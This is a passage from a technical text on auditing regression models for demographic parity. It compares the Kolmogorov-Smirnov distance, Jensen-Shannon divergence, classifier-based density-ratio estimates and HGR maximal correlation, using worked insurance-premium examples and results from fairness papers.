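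The distance also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If everyone in group A pays between 400 and 401 euros and everyone in group B pays between 402 and 403, the distance is 1. It would still be 1 if group B paid 900. Like rank correlations, the distance stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. Charpentier and colleagues consider this an advantage of comparing groups at thresholds or quantiles, and it does stop a few extreme values from dominating. But for prices, the size of the difference matters, so the auditor should also report the gap in euros. Wang and colleagues set their tolerance in Wasserstein distance, which has the same units as the predictions.

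A KS distance of 0.2 could come from a cut-off that nobody would use or from the one used to decide who gets a loan. The auditor should report where the largest gap occurs and which group has the higher selection rate there. A plot of the two CDFs is even better, because several cut-offs can have nearly the same gap, as in the sample of six.

### Ties and rounding

Rounding predictions reduces the number of cut-offs that can separate people, so it can lower the distance but never raise it. If the model in the running example rounded to the nearest ten, the only boundaries near the middle of the scale would be 45 and 55. The distance would fall from 0.383 to 0.242, although the model would have the same information about each person.

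Ties also make the standard test conservative, so it rejects less often than its stated 5% when there is no dependence. The critical value is calculated for a continuous scale, where chance gaps can occur at many points, but a model that gives grades from 1 to 6 has only five places where a gap can occur. With only two grades, each given to half the people, the distance is the difference between two proportions. The critical value is then 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and the false alarm rate is about 0.7%. A conservative test also misses more real differences.

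Models built from decision trees often give many people the same prediction. Charpentier and colleagues and Le Nhat and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction, typically no more than a millionth in Le Nhat and colleagues' experiments. They do this so that their methods for correcting unfair predictions work properly, but it would also restore the KS test's 5% false-alarm rate. But an audit's result would then change slightly from run to run. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to find out what differences chance can produce, handles ties without changing the predictions.

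### Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling

Two other tests use the gap at every prediction instead of only the largest gap. The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps over all n + m people:

T = nm / (n + m)² × Σ (F_A − F_B)².

It can detect a moderate difference that extends over much of the scale, even if the gap isn't especially large at any one point.

The Anderson-Darling statistic divides each squared gap by H(1 − H) before summing, where H is the CDF of the pooled sample. The gap's variance due to chance is proportional to H(1 − H), which is largest in the middle of the distribution and close to zero at the ends, so dividing by it gives the tails more weight. In the running example, the squared gap at 50 is 40 times the squared gap at 60 before the division and less than six times after it.

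Gursoy and Kakadiaris choose the Anderson-Darling test over KS because it is sensitive to the tails and because software that uses it to compare more than two groups is widely available. They also cite Engmann and Cousineau's argument that Anderson-Darling has more statistical power than KS and needs less data.

Neither alternative can be interpreted as a difference in selection rates. Both statistics also grow with the sample size when the groups differ, so they aren't effect sizes. An auditor can reasonably use Anderson-Darling for the test and report the KS distance as the size of the dependence.

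*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* instead trains a classifier to guess people's group and tests whether the area under its ROC curve is better than chance. A flexible classifier could learn that very high and very low predictions both suggest group B, and so detect the difference in spread that the Mann-Whitney statistic misses.

### The distance as a yardstick for fair regression

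Recent papers on fair regression mostly use the KS distance to score their methods. Feng et al. (2026), Charpentier et al. (2026) and Le Nhat et al. (2026) plot it alongside prediction error to show how much accuracy a model loses as its predictions become fairer. Feng et al. also use it to choose the settings for one version of their method. Among the settings with KS distances in the lowest 10%, they pick the one with the smallest prediction error.

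Charpentier and colleagues also use the distance to check for differences between the points where they impose parity. In one experiment, they require 25%, 50% and 75% of each group to score at or below three fixed values. If a model meets these conditions exactly, its KS distance can't exceed 0.25, because between neighbouring values both CDFs must stay within the same interval of width 0.25. This is a much weaker guarantee than full parity, but it may be enough if the three values are the cut-offs in use.

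In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) predicted rates of violent crime, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,994 American communities in the CRIME dataset. Switching from ordinary regression to the method of Agarwal and colleagues reduced the KS distance from 0.485 to 0.063, while the prediction loss rose from 0.001 to 0.003. Individual predictions fell by as much as 0.722 and rose by as much as 0.125. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, argue that customers would not accept such large increases in their premiums and would switch to a competitor.

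Small distances in these experiments are hard to interpret because of noise. Le Nhat and colleagues test their method on a fifth of the CRIME dataset, or about 400 communities. On a sample of that size, with two groups of roughly equal size, even a perfectly fair model would have an average KS distance between 0.08 and 0.09. The 0.063 that Ruf and Detyniecki report, from about 1,000 communities, may also be partly noise.

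### Cutting age into groups

The KS distance requires groups, so an auditor who wants to use it for age must first divide people into age bands. The result can depend almost entirely on where the boundaries are. In the earlier insurance example, customers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80 and pay 400 + (age − 50)² / 2 euros. Dividing them into "young" and "old" gives:

| Boundary age | KS distance |
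|---|---|
| 25 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0 |

The formula gives a premium of 450 euros at ages 40 and 60. With a boundary at 40, everyone in the younger group pays more than 450 euros, while half of the older group, those aged 40 to 60, pay 450 or less. With a boundary at 50, the two groups have the same distribution of premiums, so the auditor would find no dependence.

Using more bands helps. With bands of 20 to 40, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80, the distance between the first two is 1. In a whole population, adding a boundary can never reduce the largest distance between two bands, because the CDF of a wide band is an average of the CDFs of the narrower bands inside it. In a sample, however, narrower bands contain fewer people. If an auditor divides 200 drivers into six equal bands, each band has about 33 people, and the critical value for a single pair is 0.33 before any correction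 for comparing 15 pairs. The auditor should fix the boundaries before looking at the predictions, because otherwise it is easy to choose boundaries that give the desired answer.

Grouping people by age loses information even if the prediction rises steadily with age, because a 51-year-old and a 79-year-old may fall in the same group. If age and the prediction are jointly normal, splitting people at the median age multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. Detecting a weak dependence with this reduced correlation takes about 57% more people than using exact ages.

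Ethnicity raises the same problem when the data describe places rather than individuals. In the CRIME dataset, Ruf and Detyniecki divide communities by whether most residents are white. Charpentier et al. and Le Nhat et al. divide them by the proportion of African-American residents, which gives groups of 1,032 and 962. Feng et al. use four categories based on the predominant race. The KS distances in these papers are therefore not directly comparable, because the same model could get a different score under each grouping.

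## Jensen-Shannon divergence and the problem of estimating densities

The KS distance depends on the gap at a single cut-off, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares how common each prediction is in each group over the whole scale. JSD builds on the older Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

If predictions take a limited number of values, the KL divergence of distribution P from distribution Q is

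KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of people with prediction x. For continuous predictions, densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. The result is zero only if the distributions are the same. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits, and natural logarithms give one in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence is awkward for an audit because it depends on which group comes first. In the variant of the running example where the groups have equal means but standard deviations of 5 and 10, it is 0.46 bits from A to B and 1.16 bits from B to A. It is also infinite if some predictions occur in the first group and never in the second.

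Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures that stay finite in such cases. JSD compares each group with the pooled distribution M, which is the average of the two groups' distributions:

JSD = ½ KL(A, M) + ½ KL(B, M).

Since group A makes up half of M, A(x) / M(x) can't exceed 2 and its logarithm can't exceed 1. JSD therefore lies between 0 and 1 bit for two equal groups. It is 0 when the groups have the same distribution and 1 when they have no predictions in common.

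With more groups, or groups of different sizes, M is the distribution of predictions in the whole population, and the formula weights each group's divergence by its share of the population, π:

JSD = Σ π_s × KL(P_s, M).

### A calculation by hand

The running example's predictions, sorted into four bins, give:

| | Below 45 | 45 to 50 | 50 to 55 | Above 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30.9% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
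| Group B | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| Pooled | 18.8% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Group A / pooled | 1.64 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| log₂ of that ratio | 0.72 | 0.29 | −0.37 | −1.49 |
| Group A × log₂ | 0.221 | 0.113 | −0.089 | −0.100 |

The last row adds up to 0.145. Group B is the mirror image of group A, so its divergence is the same, and the JSD is 0.145 bits.

Without bins, the JSD is 0.161 bits. This value has to be computed numerically because, as Nielsen (2025) notes in *Two Types of Geometric Jensen–Shannon Divergences*, no formula is known for the JSD between two normal distributions. For groups of equal size and spread, Łazęcka and Mielniczuk (2020) reduce the calculation to one integral in *Analysis of Information-Based Nonparametric Variable Selection Criteria*. They subtract the entropy within a group from the entropy of the pooled distribution, where entropy measures how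 unpredictable a value is. In the example, this gives 4.53 − 4.37 = 0.16 bits. They also prove that the JSD always rises as the means move apart.

### What a prediction reveals about the group

The weighted JSD equals the mutual information between Ŷ and S, which is the average amount of information that a prediction provides about a person's group. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of group A's density to the pooled density at a given prediction equals the probability that a person with that prediction belongs to A, divided by A's share of the population. Substituting the second ratio for the first in the formula for JSD gives the formula for mutual information.

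In the running example, a person is equally likely to be in either group before we see their prediction, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. A prediction of 50 removes none of this uncertainty, because it is equally common in both groups. A prediction of 60 gives the person an 88% probability of being in group B, which removes 0.47 bits. The average reduction over everyone is 0.16 bits.

The weighted JSD can't exceed the entropy of S, because a prediction can't contain more information about the group than the group label itself does. This limit is 1 bit for two equal groups, 2 bits for four equal groups, and 0.47 bits for two groups if group B makes up 10% of the population. With the same standardized gap of 1, reducing group B from half the population to 10% lowers the weighted JSD from 0.161 to 0.062 bits. Dividing by the upper limit gives 16% for equal groups and 13% for the smaller group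 B, so this adjustment removes most of the effect of group size, but not all.

Some software returns the square root of the JSD, often called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Unlike the divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For the running example, it is 0.40 in base 2. SciPy, a widely used Python library, has a function that returns this distance using natural logarithms by default, which gives 0.33. An auditor who expects the divergence in bits could read this as about twice the true value.

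The square root of the JSD is also easier to interpret when the dependence is weak. For small d, the JSD is roughly 0.18 × d² bits, so halving d cuts it to a quarter. At d = 0.1 the JSD is only 0.0018 bits, which looks negligible, although the worst cut-off still produces a gap of 4 percentage points. The square root is 0.042, close to the KS distance of 0.040.

### Differences in spread and groups within groups

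In the variant with equal means and unequal spreads, the JSD is 0.134 bits, which is 83% of its value in the main example. The KS distance falls by more than half, from 0.383 to 0.161. JSD adds up the differences in the middle and at both ends, while the KS distance is only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

JSD also does not require the groups to be ordered, so an auditor can compute it for many ethnic groups at once, or for combinations of attributes. Suppose a model gives a score of 40 to every young man and old woman, and 60 to every young woman and old man, and the four groups are equally large. Half the men and half the women score 40, so the JSD by sex is zero, and the JSD by age group is zero for the same reason. Across the four combinations it is 1 bit, because an auditor can tell from the score which pair of combinations a person belongs to. Researchers call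 such hidden disparities fairness gerrymandering.

### Direction, distance and small minorities

Swapping the labels of two groups leaves the JSD unchanged, so it can't show which group gets the higher predictions. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the predictions are. If a model gives everyone in group A a grade of 1 and everyone in group B a grade of 2, the JSD is 1 bit, and it would be the same if group B's grade were 6. Scrambling the order of the grades also leaves the JSD unchanged, although it can change a rank correlation or the KS distance.

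JSD therefore changes little once the groups barely overlap. With normal predictions and equal spreads, raising d from 1 to 2 increases JSD from 0.16 to 0.49 bits, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases JSD only from 0.91 to 0.99 bits.

A small minority has little influence on the weighted JSD. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions don't overlap with anyone else's, the JSD is only 0.08 bits, half its value in the running example. An auditor can prevent this by giving the groups equal weights, but the result is then the mutual information for an imaginary population with groups of equal size. It is simpler to keep the weighted JSD and also report each group's divergence from the pool.

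### How the number of bins changes the answer

All these figures assume that the auditor knows the distributions. With only a sample, the auditor has to estimate the densities first.

A histogram is the simplest method. Merging bins can only hide differences, so in the whole population fewer bins never give a higher JSD. In a sample, more bins also create differences by chance. With n people, this adds roughly

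(bins − 1) × (groups − 1) / (2n × ln 2) bits

to the average result. The table applies this approximation to samples of 100 people per group. The last column shows what the auditor would find, on average, if predictions were independent of the group.

| Bins | JSD in the whole population | Average in a sample | Average if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, divided at 50 | 0.109 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
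| 4, mostly 5 points wide | 0.145 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 10, mostly 2.5 points wide | 0.157 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 22, mostly 1 point wide | 0.160 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| So narrow that nobody shares one | 0.161 | 1 | 1 |

With four bins, the two errors almost cancel. In the last row, no bin contains members of both groups, so the histogram shows no overlap between the groups, regardless of their true distributions. An auditor could get almost any answer between 0.11 and 1 by choosing the number of bins.

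A JSD reported without its bins is therefore close to meaningless. The auditor should choose the bins before seeing the results and use the same ones for every model compared. The bins should also suit the spread of the predictions, since bins taken from the range of the target may be too wide.

### Smoothing and fitted curves

Kernel density estimation replaces each person's prediction with a small bump, usually a normal curve, and averages the bumps within each group. The standard deviation of the bump is the bandwidth, h. This avoids the arbitrary edges of bins, but the bandwidth has much the same effect as bin width.

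In the running example, smoothing a very large sample with bandwidth h raises the standard deviation within each group from 5 to √(25 + h²) and leaves the means unchanged, so the groups overlap more. The JSD falls from 0.161 bits to 0.155 with a bandwidth of 1 point, 0.131 with 2.5 points and 0.085 with 5 points. A common rule of thumb, 1.06 standard deviations divided by the fifth root of the group's size, gives a bandwidth of about 2.1 points for a group of 100 people. Smoothing by that amount would lower the JSD to about 0.14, though chance differences between the groups would push the estimate back up. In a finite sample, a bandwidth close to zero gives each person a separate spike, and the JSD approaches 1, as it does with very narrow bins.

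An auditor can avoid both choices by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) does this for a tool that helps American surgeons decide whether to accept a donated kidney. The tool predicts how long a patient will wait for another offer and how likely the patient is to die first. The paper assumes both predictions follow Weibull distributions, a flexible two-parameter family for which the KL divergence has an exact formula.

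However, the result can be wrong if the data don't fit the assumptions. Telukunta and colleagues add the divergences for the two predictions, which is correct only if waiting time and risk of death are independent within each group. Yet among the ten patients in their example, the three with the shortest predicted waits (6, 6 and 10 months) also have the three lowest risks of death, at 1% or 2%.

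### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

JSD depends on the densities only through their ratio, so an auditor can try to estimate the ratio directly. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, given the prediction. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into density ratios. The method needs only the regression model's predictions and the attribute, not access to the model.

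They summarize the result in two ways. The mutual information is the average, over all n people, of

log₂(estimated probability of the person's actual group / that group's share of the sample).

In the running example, a member of group B with a prediction of 60 contributes log₂(0.88 / 0.5) ≈ 0.82 bits. A member of group A with the same prediction contributes log₂(0.12 / 0.5) ≈ −2.07 bits, because that prediction suggests group B. Steinberg and colleagues divide the average contribution by the entropy of S to get a scale from 0 to 1.

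Steinberg and colleagues' other summary is the average of the density ratio itself, which is 1 if the predictions are independent of the group. This average is much harder to interpret. For two equal groups with normal predictions and equal spreads, its true value is (1 + e^(d²)) / 2. That is 1.9 at d = 1, 28 at d = 2 and 4,052 at d = 3, while the JSD is 0.16, 0.49 and 0.76. In the variant with unequal spreads, the average is 1.26 with group A's density in the numerator and infinite with group B's. Steinberg and colleagues warn that one person can dominate the average, and they found mutual information more numerically robust.

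They tested both summaries on simulated samples of 1,000 people, using a classifier that could learn curved patterns and scoring it on people it had not been trained on. When the groups' scores differed only in spread, the classifier guessed group no better than chance, but its probabilities still carried information, with a normalized mutual information of 0.08. In a fair scenario it was −0.003. True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate on new people can be if the classifier has learned patterns that were only noise. This is an advantage over a histogram estimate, which can only err upwards when scores and group are independent.

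The weakness is that a low score can mean either a fair model or a poor classifier. Ordinary logistic regression, given only the prediction, can learn that higher predictions suggest group B, but it can't learn that both very high and very low predictions do. It has exactly the right form for the running example, but in the variant with unequal spreads it would assign everyone a probability of about one half, and the measured dependence would be almost zero.

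### How much the choice of classifier matters

Almajed and colleagues scored their 22 models on each task by the average density ratio, which they estimated in several ways. The three datasets cover about 20,000 law students, 2,000 communities and 1,300 insurance customers. If the estimators were interchangeable, they would rank the models in the same order.

The table shows the rank correlations between the scores for demographic parity.

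| Estimators compared | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression and lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression and Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Ridge and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernel | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

Ridge and lasso are versions of logistic regression that penalize large coefficients. With a single input there is little to penalize, so the three classifiers are almost the same and their agreement is little evidence that they are right. The kernel versions can learn curved patterns. With only 22 models, the correlations between ridge and the polynomial kernel are not significantly different from zero. The −0.58 and −0.67 in the last row are significant, so on those two datasets one kernel tended to rate models as fairer when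 the other rated them as less fair.

Almajed and colleagues also tried least-squares methods that fit the density ratio without a classifier. These agreed only weakly with logistic regression, with correlations of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.08 for the basic version. Changing one setting of a related method from 0.25 to 1 gave results that correlated with the originals at −0.18, 0.72 and 0.27. The correlations between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 in the first comparison but 0.04, −0.65 and 0.23 in this second one, so even repeating the same procedure may change the ranking.

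Extreme probabilities explain part of the problem. If a classifier raises one person's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, the density ratio for that person jumps from 999 to 9,999. For one model of the crime data, the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999, and the average ratio was 79.8. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced the average to 46.2, capping them at 0.99 reduced it to 8.2, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, which is below the value for perfect fairness.

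To check this explanation, they created 40 datasets of 1,000 people in which the gap between two normal groups rose from 0 to 3.9 standard deviations. For gaps below 1, the estimates from logistic regression and the polynomial kernel had a correlation of 0.94. For gaps of 3 or more, the correlation was −0.12, and a cap of 0.99 raised it to 0.98. At such gaps the true average ratio runs from about 4,000 to 2 million, which can hardly be estimated from 1,000 people. But on the real data, the same cap helped in some cases, changed nothing in others, and slightly reduced the agreement between the two kernels for law students.

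These results are strong evidence against ranking models by their average density ratio, but weaker evidence against JSD, which the study didn't test. If the classifier predicts the right group, the same jump from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only about 0.001 bits to a person's contribution to the mutual information. A confident mistake has a larger effect, but the logarithm limits it. The choice between a straight and a curved classifier would still affect JSD, so an auditor should try at least one of each and compare the results with a plot of the two CDFs.

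### Setting the strength of a fairness penalty

JSD can also help a modeller decide how strongly to enforce parity. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to minimize prediction error plus λ times a measure of dependence. A higher λ makes the predictions less dependent on the attributes and usually less accurate.

Lee and colleagues measure dependence with distance covariance, which tests whether pairs of people who differ more in the attribute also differ more in their predictions. Its population value is zero only when the predictions and the attribute are independent, and it works for age without dividing it into bins. They compare two versions for handling several attributes at once. The concatenated version treats a person's attributes as a single vector. The joint version also counts dependence among the attributes,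 such as a link between age and ethnicity, which no change in the predictions can remove.

Lee and colleagues rejected average predictions and p-values as guides for choosing λ because of the weaknesses described earlier. They chose JSD partly because a low penalty doesn't guarantee similar distributions. The penalty, distance covariance, also depends on scale, so a model can lower it by squeezing its predictions closer together, which leaves the JSD unchanged.

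They first applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among American defendants, with sex, ethnicity and age as the attributes. The JSD requires groups, so for this step only they divided age into three bands, which combined with two sexes and four ethnic categories to give 24 groups. On the data used to choose λ, the JSD was 0.194 without a penalty. With the joint version, it fell to 0.029 at λ = 10. Increasing λ to 40 reduced it only a little further, to 0.019, and it rose slightly after that.

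Lee and colleagues chose λ = 10 for the joint version and λ = 25 for the concatenated one because these gave nearly the same JSD. On new data, the concatenated version reduced the JSD from 0.188 to 0.030, and accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. The joint version's accuracy was 64.6%. Tests still decisively rejected independence, as they expected, because they had aimed only to reduce dependence.

The other application was a regression model of claims on 100,000 motor insurance policies, with sex and ten regions as the attributes. At λ = 40, the concatenated version cut the JSD on new data from 0.028 to 0.002, while the prediction error (Poisson deviance) rose by only 0.8%. Here the concatenated version was more accurate than the joint one at the same JSD.

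The two sets of numbers are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, so the values could be in bits or nats, and the samples differ greatly in size. The COMPAS data for choosing λ contain about 1,500 people, about 60 per group on average, and the JSD never fell much below 0.02. The insurance data contain about 1,200 policies per group, and the JSD fell to 0.0005. Some of the dependence that seemed impossible to remove from the COMPAS predictions may therefore have been sampling noise. If so, raising λ further would have reduced accuracy without making the model fairer.

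## HGR maximal correlation: definition, properties and cases that can be solved exactly

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients work with exact ages but can miss a U-shaped pattern. The KS distance and JSD can detect any difference between groups, but auditors normally have to cut age into bands to use them. Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation works without bands and, when computed for a whole population, detects any dependence between predictions and age.

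It is the highest Pearson correlation that anyone can obtain by transforming the prediction and the attribute:

HGR(Ŷ, S) = max over f and g of corr(f(Ŷ), g(S)).

The function f maps each prediction to a number, and g does the same for each value of the attribute. Any functions are allowed as long as their outputs vary and have finite variance. The maximal correlation is never negative, because reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of the correlation.

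According to *The Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2014), Hirschfeld (1935) introduced the measure for discrete variables and Gebelein (1941) for continuous ones. Rényi then compared it with other measures of dependence. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui brought it to fairness research in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (2019). They proposed it for attributes such as age, mixed ethnicity or financial status, where any threshold between groups would be arbitrary. More recently, *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) used it to score the fairness of regression models.

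### A variable and its square

Under the earlier U-shaped formula of 400 + (age − 50)² / 2, three customers aged 30, 50 and 70 pay 600, 400 and 600 euros, and Pearson's correlation is 0.

Now let g replace each age with (age − 50)². The ages become 400, 0 and 400, and the premium is 400 plus half the new number. The correlation is 1, so HGR is 1.

Transforming the age was enough here, but *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2015) gives a case in which both variables need transforming. In insurance terms, suppose every customer's age is either 10 or 20 years from 50, and their premium is the same number of euros from 400. Separate coin tosses decide whether the age is above or below 50 and whether the premium is above or below 400. The average premium is 400 euros at every age, and the average age is 50 at every premium, so a table of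 averages would show no dependence. But the squared distances of age from 50 and premium from 400 are always equal, so HGR is again 1.

### Rényi's properties

Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, set out seven requirements for a good measure of dependence and showed that maximal correlation meets all of them. The three simplest are that the measure must exist for any two non-constant variables, lie between 0 and 1, and stay the same when the variables are swapped.

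**HGR is zero only if the variables are independent.** Let f be 1 for predictions below some cut-off and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for the attribute. If HGR is zero, these two indicators are uncorrelated for every pair of cut-offs, so Ŷ and S are independent. An HGR of zero is therefore equivalent to demographic parity.

The same argument gives a link to the KS distance. For two groups with population shares p and q, the correlation between group and acceptance at a given cut-off is

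(gap in acceptance rates) × √(pq) / √(a(1 − a)),

where a is the overall acceptance rate. HGR is at least as large as this for every cut-off. Since √(a(1 − a)) is never more than 1/2, HGR is at least 2√(pq) times the KS distance. With equal groups, that factor is 1. An HGR of 0.10 then guarantees that no common cut-off accepts the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage points apart.

**HGR is 1 if a function of one variable equals a function of the other.** This happens when the attribute completely determines the prediction, but the coin-toss example shows that it happens in other cases too, so an HGR of 1 doesn't mean that anyone could work out a customer's premium from their age.

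**One-to-one transformations leave HGR unchanged.** A model of a premium and a model of its logarithm get the same value, because f can undo the logarithm. Unlike with a rank correlation, the transformation doesn't have to preserve order. The drawback is that HGR ignores how large the differences between predictions are, an objection that *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) raises.

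**For jointly normal variables, HGR equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.** Gebelein proved this in 1941. If age and prediction are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.3, no transformations of the two variables can have a correlation above 0.3. Pearson's correlation then measures the strength of the dependence as well as HGR does, and its sign also shows the direction.

Few other continuous cases have an exact answer. Rényi reports one, in which a point is spread evenly over a disc. If the horizontal axis is age and the vertical axis is the prediction, the predictions have the same average at every age but vary most in middle age. Pearson's correlation is 0, and it stays 0 if only one of the variables is transformed. The squares of the two coordinates, measured from the centre, have a correlation of −1/3, because a point far from the centre horizontally can't be far from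 it vertically. Reversing the sign of one square gives the maximum correlation, so HGR is 1/3.

The "max" in the definition should strictly be a supremum, the smallest number that no correlation exceeds, because a maximum may not exist. Rényi gives an example where the correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1 but no pair of functions reaches it. When both variables take finitely many values, some pair of functions always reaches the supremum.

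### Calculating HGR from a table

In 1975, Witsenhausen showed how to compute HGR without searching over all functions when the variables take a limited number of values. The auditor makes a table of the share of people in each combination of group and prediction, then divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column totals. HGR is the second-largest singular value of the resulting matrix. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix links patterns across its rows to patterns across its columns.

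Suppose a model gives low, middle and high grades to two equal groups:

| Share of all people | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |

Both groups have the same average grade, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are zero. The entry for group A and a low grade becomes 0.05 / √(0.50 × 0.20) = 0.158. The full matrix is:

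| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.158 | 0.730 | 0.158 |
| Group B | 0.474 | 0.365 | 0.474 |

The squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, which here is 0.025 + 0.533 + 0.025 + 0.225 + 0.133 + 0.225 = 1.167. A matrix with two rows has only two singular values, and the largest is always 1 for a table prepared this way. HGR is the other singular value, so its square is 1.167 − 1 = 0.167 and HGR = √0.167 ≈ 0.41.

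Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013), in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, give a short proof of Witsenhausen's result. When f and g have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation can be computed by multiplying each entry of the matrix by a weighted value of f and a weighted value of g, then summing the products. The largest singular value, 1, corresponds to constant functions. The definition of HGR excludes these because they have no variance, so the maximal correlation is the second-largest singular value.

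The method also yields the functions that maximize the correlation, so nobody has to guess in advance which grades to group together. In this table, the best f gives low and high grades one value and middle grades another. 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a low or high grade, and the correlation between being in group B and having such a grade is 0.5 × 0.4 / √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.41.

With three or more groups and at least three different predictions, two or more singular values remain after the first. The sum of squares then no longer determines the maximal correlation, so the auditor needs software to compute the full singular value decomposition, which takes a single command in most statistical packages.

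### Two groups and a continuous prediction

When S has only two values, HGR has a simple form even if the prediction is continuous. If group A is coded as 0 and group B as 1, any function g of S also takes just two values, so it only shifts and rescales S and can't change the size of the correlation. Computing HGR therefore only requires maximizing over f.

Let η(Ŷ) be the probability that a person with prediction Ŷ belongs to group B. This is also the average of S among people with that prediction, so the covariance of any f(Ŷ) with S is the same as its covariance with η(Ŷ). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

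corr(f(Ŷ), S) = Cov(f, η) / (SD(f) × SD(S)) ≤ SD(η) / SD(S).

Choosing f = η turns the inequality into an equality. Hence

HGR² = Var(η(Ŷ)) / Var(S).

If predictions are independent of the group, η is the same for everyone and HGR is 0. If the prediction determines the group, η is always 0 or 1, like S, and HGR is 1.

In the running example, the two normal densities give

η(Ŷ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Ŷ − 50)/5)).

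A person with a prediction of 45, for example, has a 27% chance of being in group B. Numerical integration over all predictions gives a variance of 0.051 for η. Dividing this by the variance of S, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives an HGR² of 0.204, so HGR is about 0.45.

HGR is 0.452 and Pearson's correlation is 0.447. Searching over all functions adds so little because η is close to a straight line across the range where most predictions fall. Group size affects HGR much as it affects Pearson's correlation. If d stays at 1 but only 10% of people are in group B, HGR falls to 0.32.

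Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, express the two-group result in another form, 1 − MSE / Var(S), where MSE is the smallest possible mean squared error in guessing S from Ŷ. In the example this is 1 − 0.199 / 0.25 = 0.204. HGR² is therefore the share of the variance in group membership that the prediction can explain.

HGR² also equals the difference between two average probabilities. If someone used the predictions to estimate each person's probability of being in group B, the estimates would average 60.2% for members of B and 39.8% for members of A, a difference of 20.4 percentage points. This may be the easiest version for an auditor to explain to a regulator.

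Rounding or grouping the predictions cannot raise HGR in a whole population, because any function of the grouped predictions is also a function of the original ones and is already included in the maximum over f. In the example, HGR is 0.452 without bins, 0.433 with the four bins used earlier for JSD, and 0.383 if the auditor knows only whether each prediction is above 50.

### The chi-squared bound

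The sum of squares used for the grade table is closely related to the familiar chi-squared statistic. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the actual share of people in each cell with the share expected under independence:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected.

For the grade table this is 0.167, which equals the square of HGR. Multiplying it by the number of people gives the usual chi-squared statistic, which would be 33.3 for 200 people.

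In general, χ² is the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the first, and HGR² is the largest of those squares, so HGR² can't exceed χ². With two groups, only one singular value remains after the first, so χ² equals HGR². With K groups, at most K − 1 remain and none is larger than HGR, so χ² can be up to K − 1 times HGR². For four ethnic groups, the square root of χ² could be as much as 73% larger than HGR.

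For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and χ² can overstate HGR² by any amount. If age and prediction are jointly normal with correlation r, then χ² = r² / (1 − r²). At r = 0.9, χ² is 4.26, while HGR² is 0.81.

| Case | Pearson (absolute) | Best when transforming one variable | HGR | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| Equal means, unequal spreads | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
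| Jointly normal, r = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Even spread over a disc | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.483 |
| U-shaped premium by age | 0 | 1 | 1 | not defined |

The values never decrease from left to right, as Rényi proved in general. The χ² upper bound on HGR is useful because computing it requires no search over functions. Mary and colleagues train models with a penalty of this kind, since reducing an upper bound towards zero also reduces HGR towards zero. Grari and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that the gap between χ² and HGR can make the penalty too heavy for good regression models when the dependence is strong. This warning does not apply to an audit with two groups, where the bound is exact.

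### One number for any attribute

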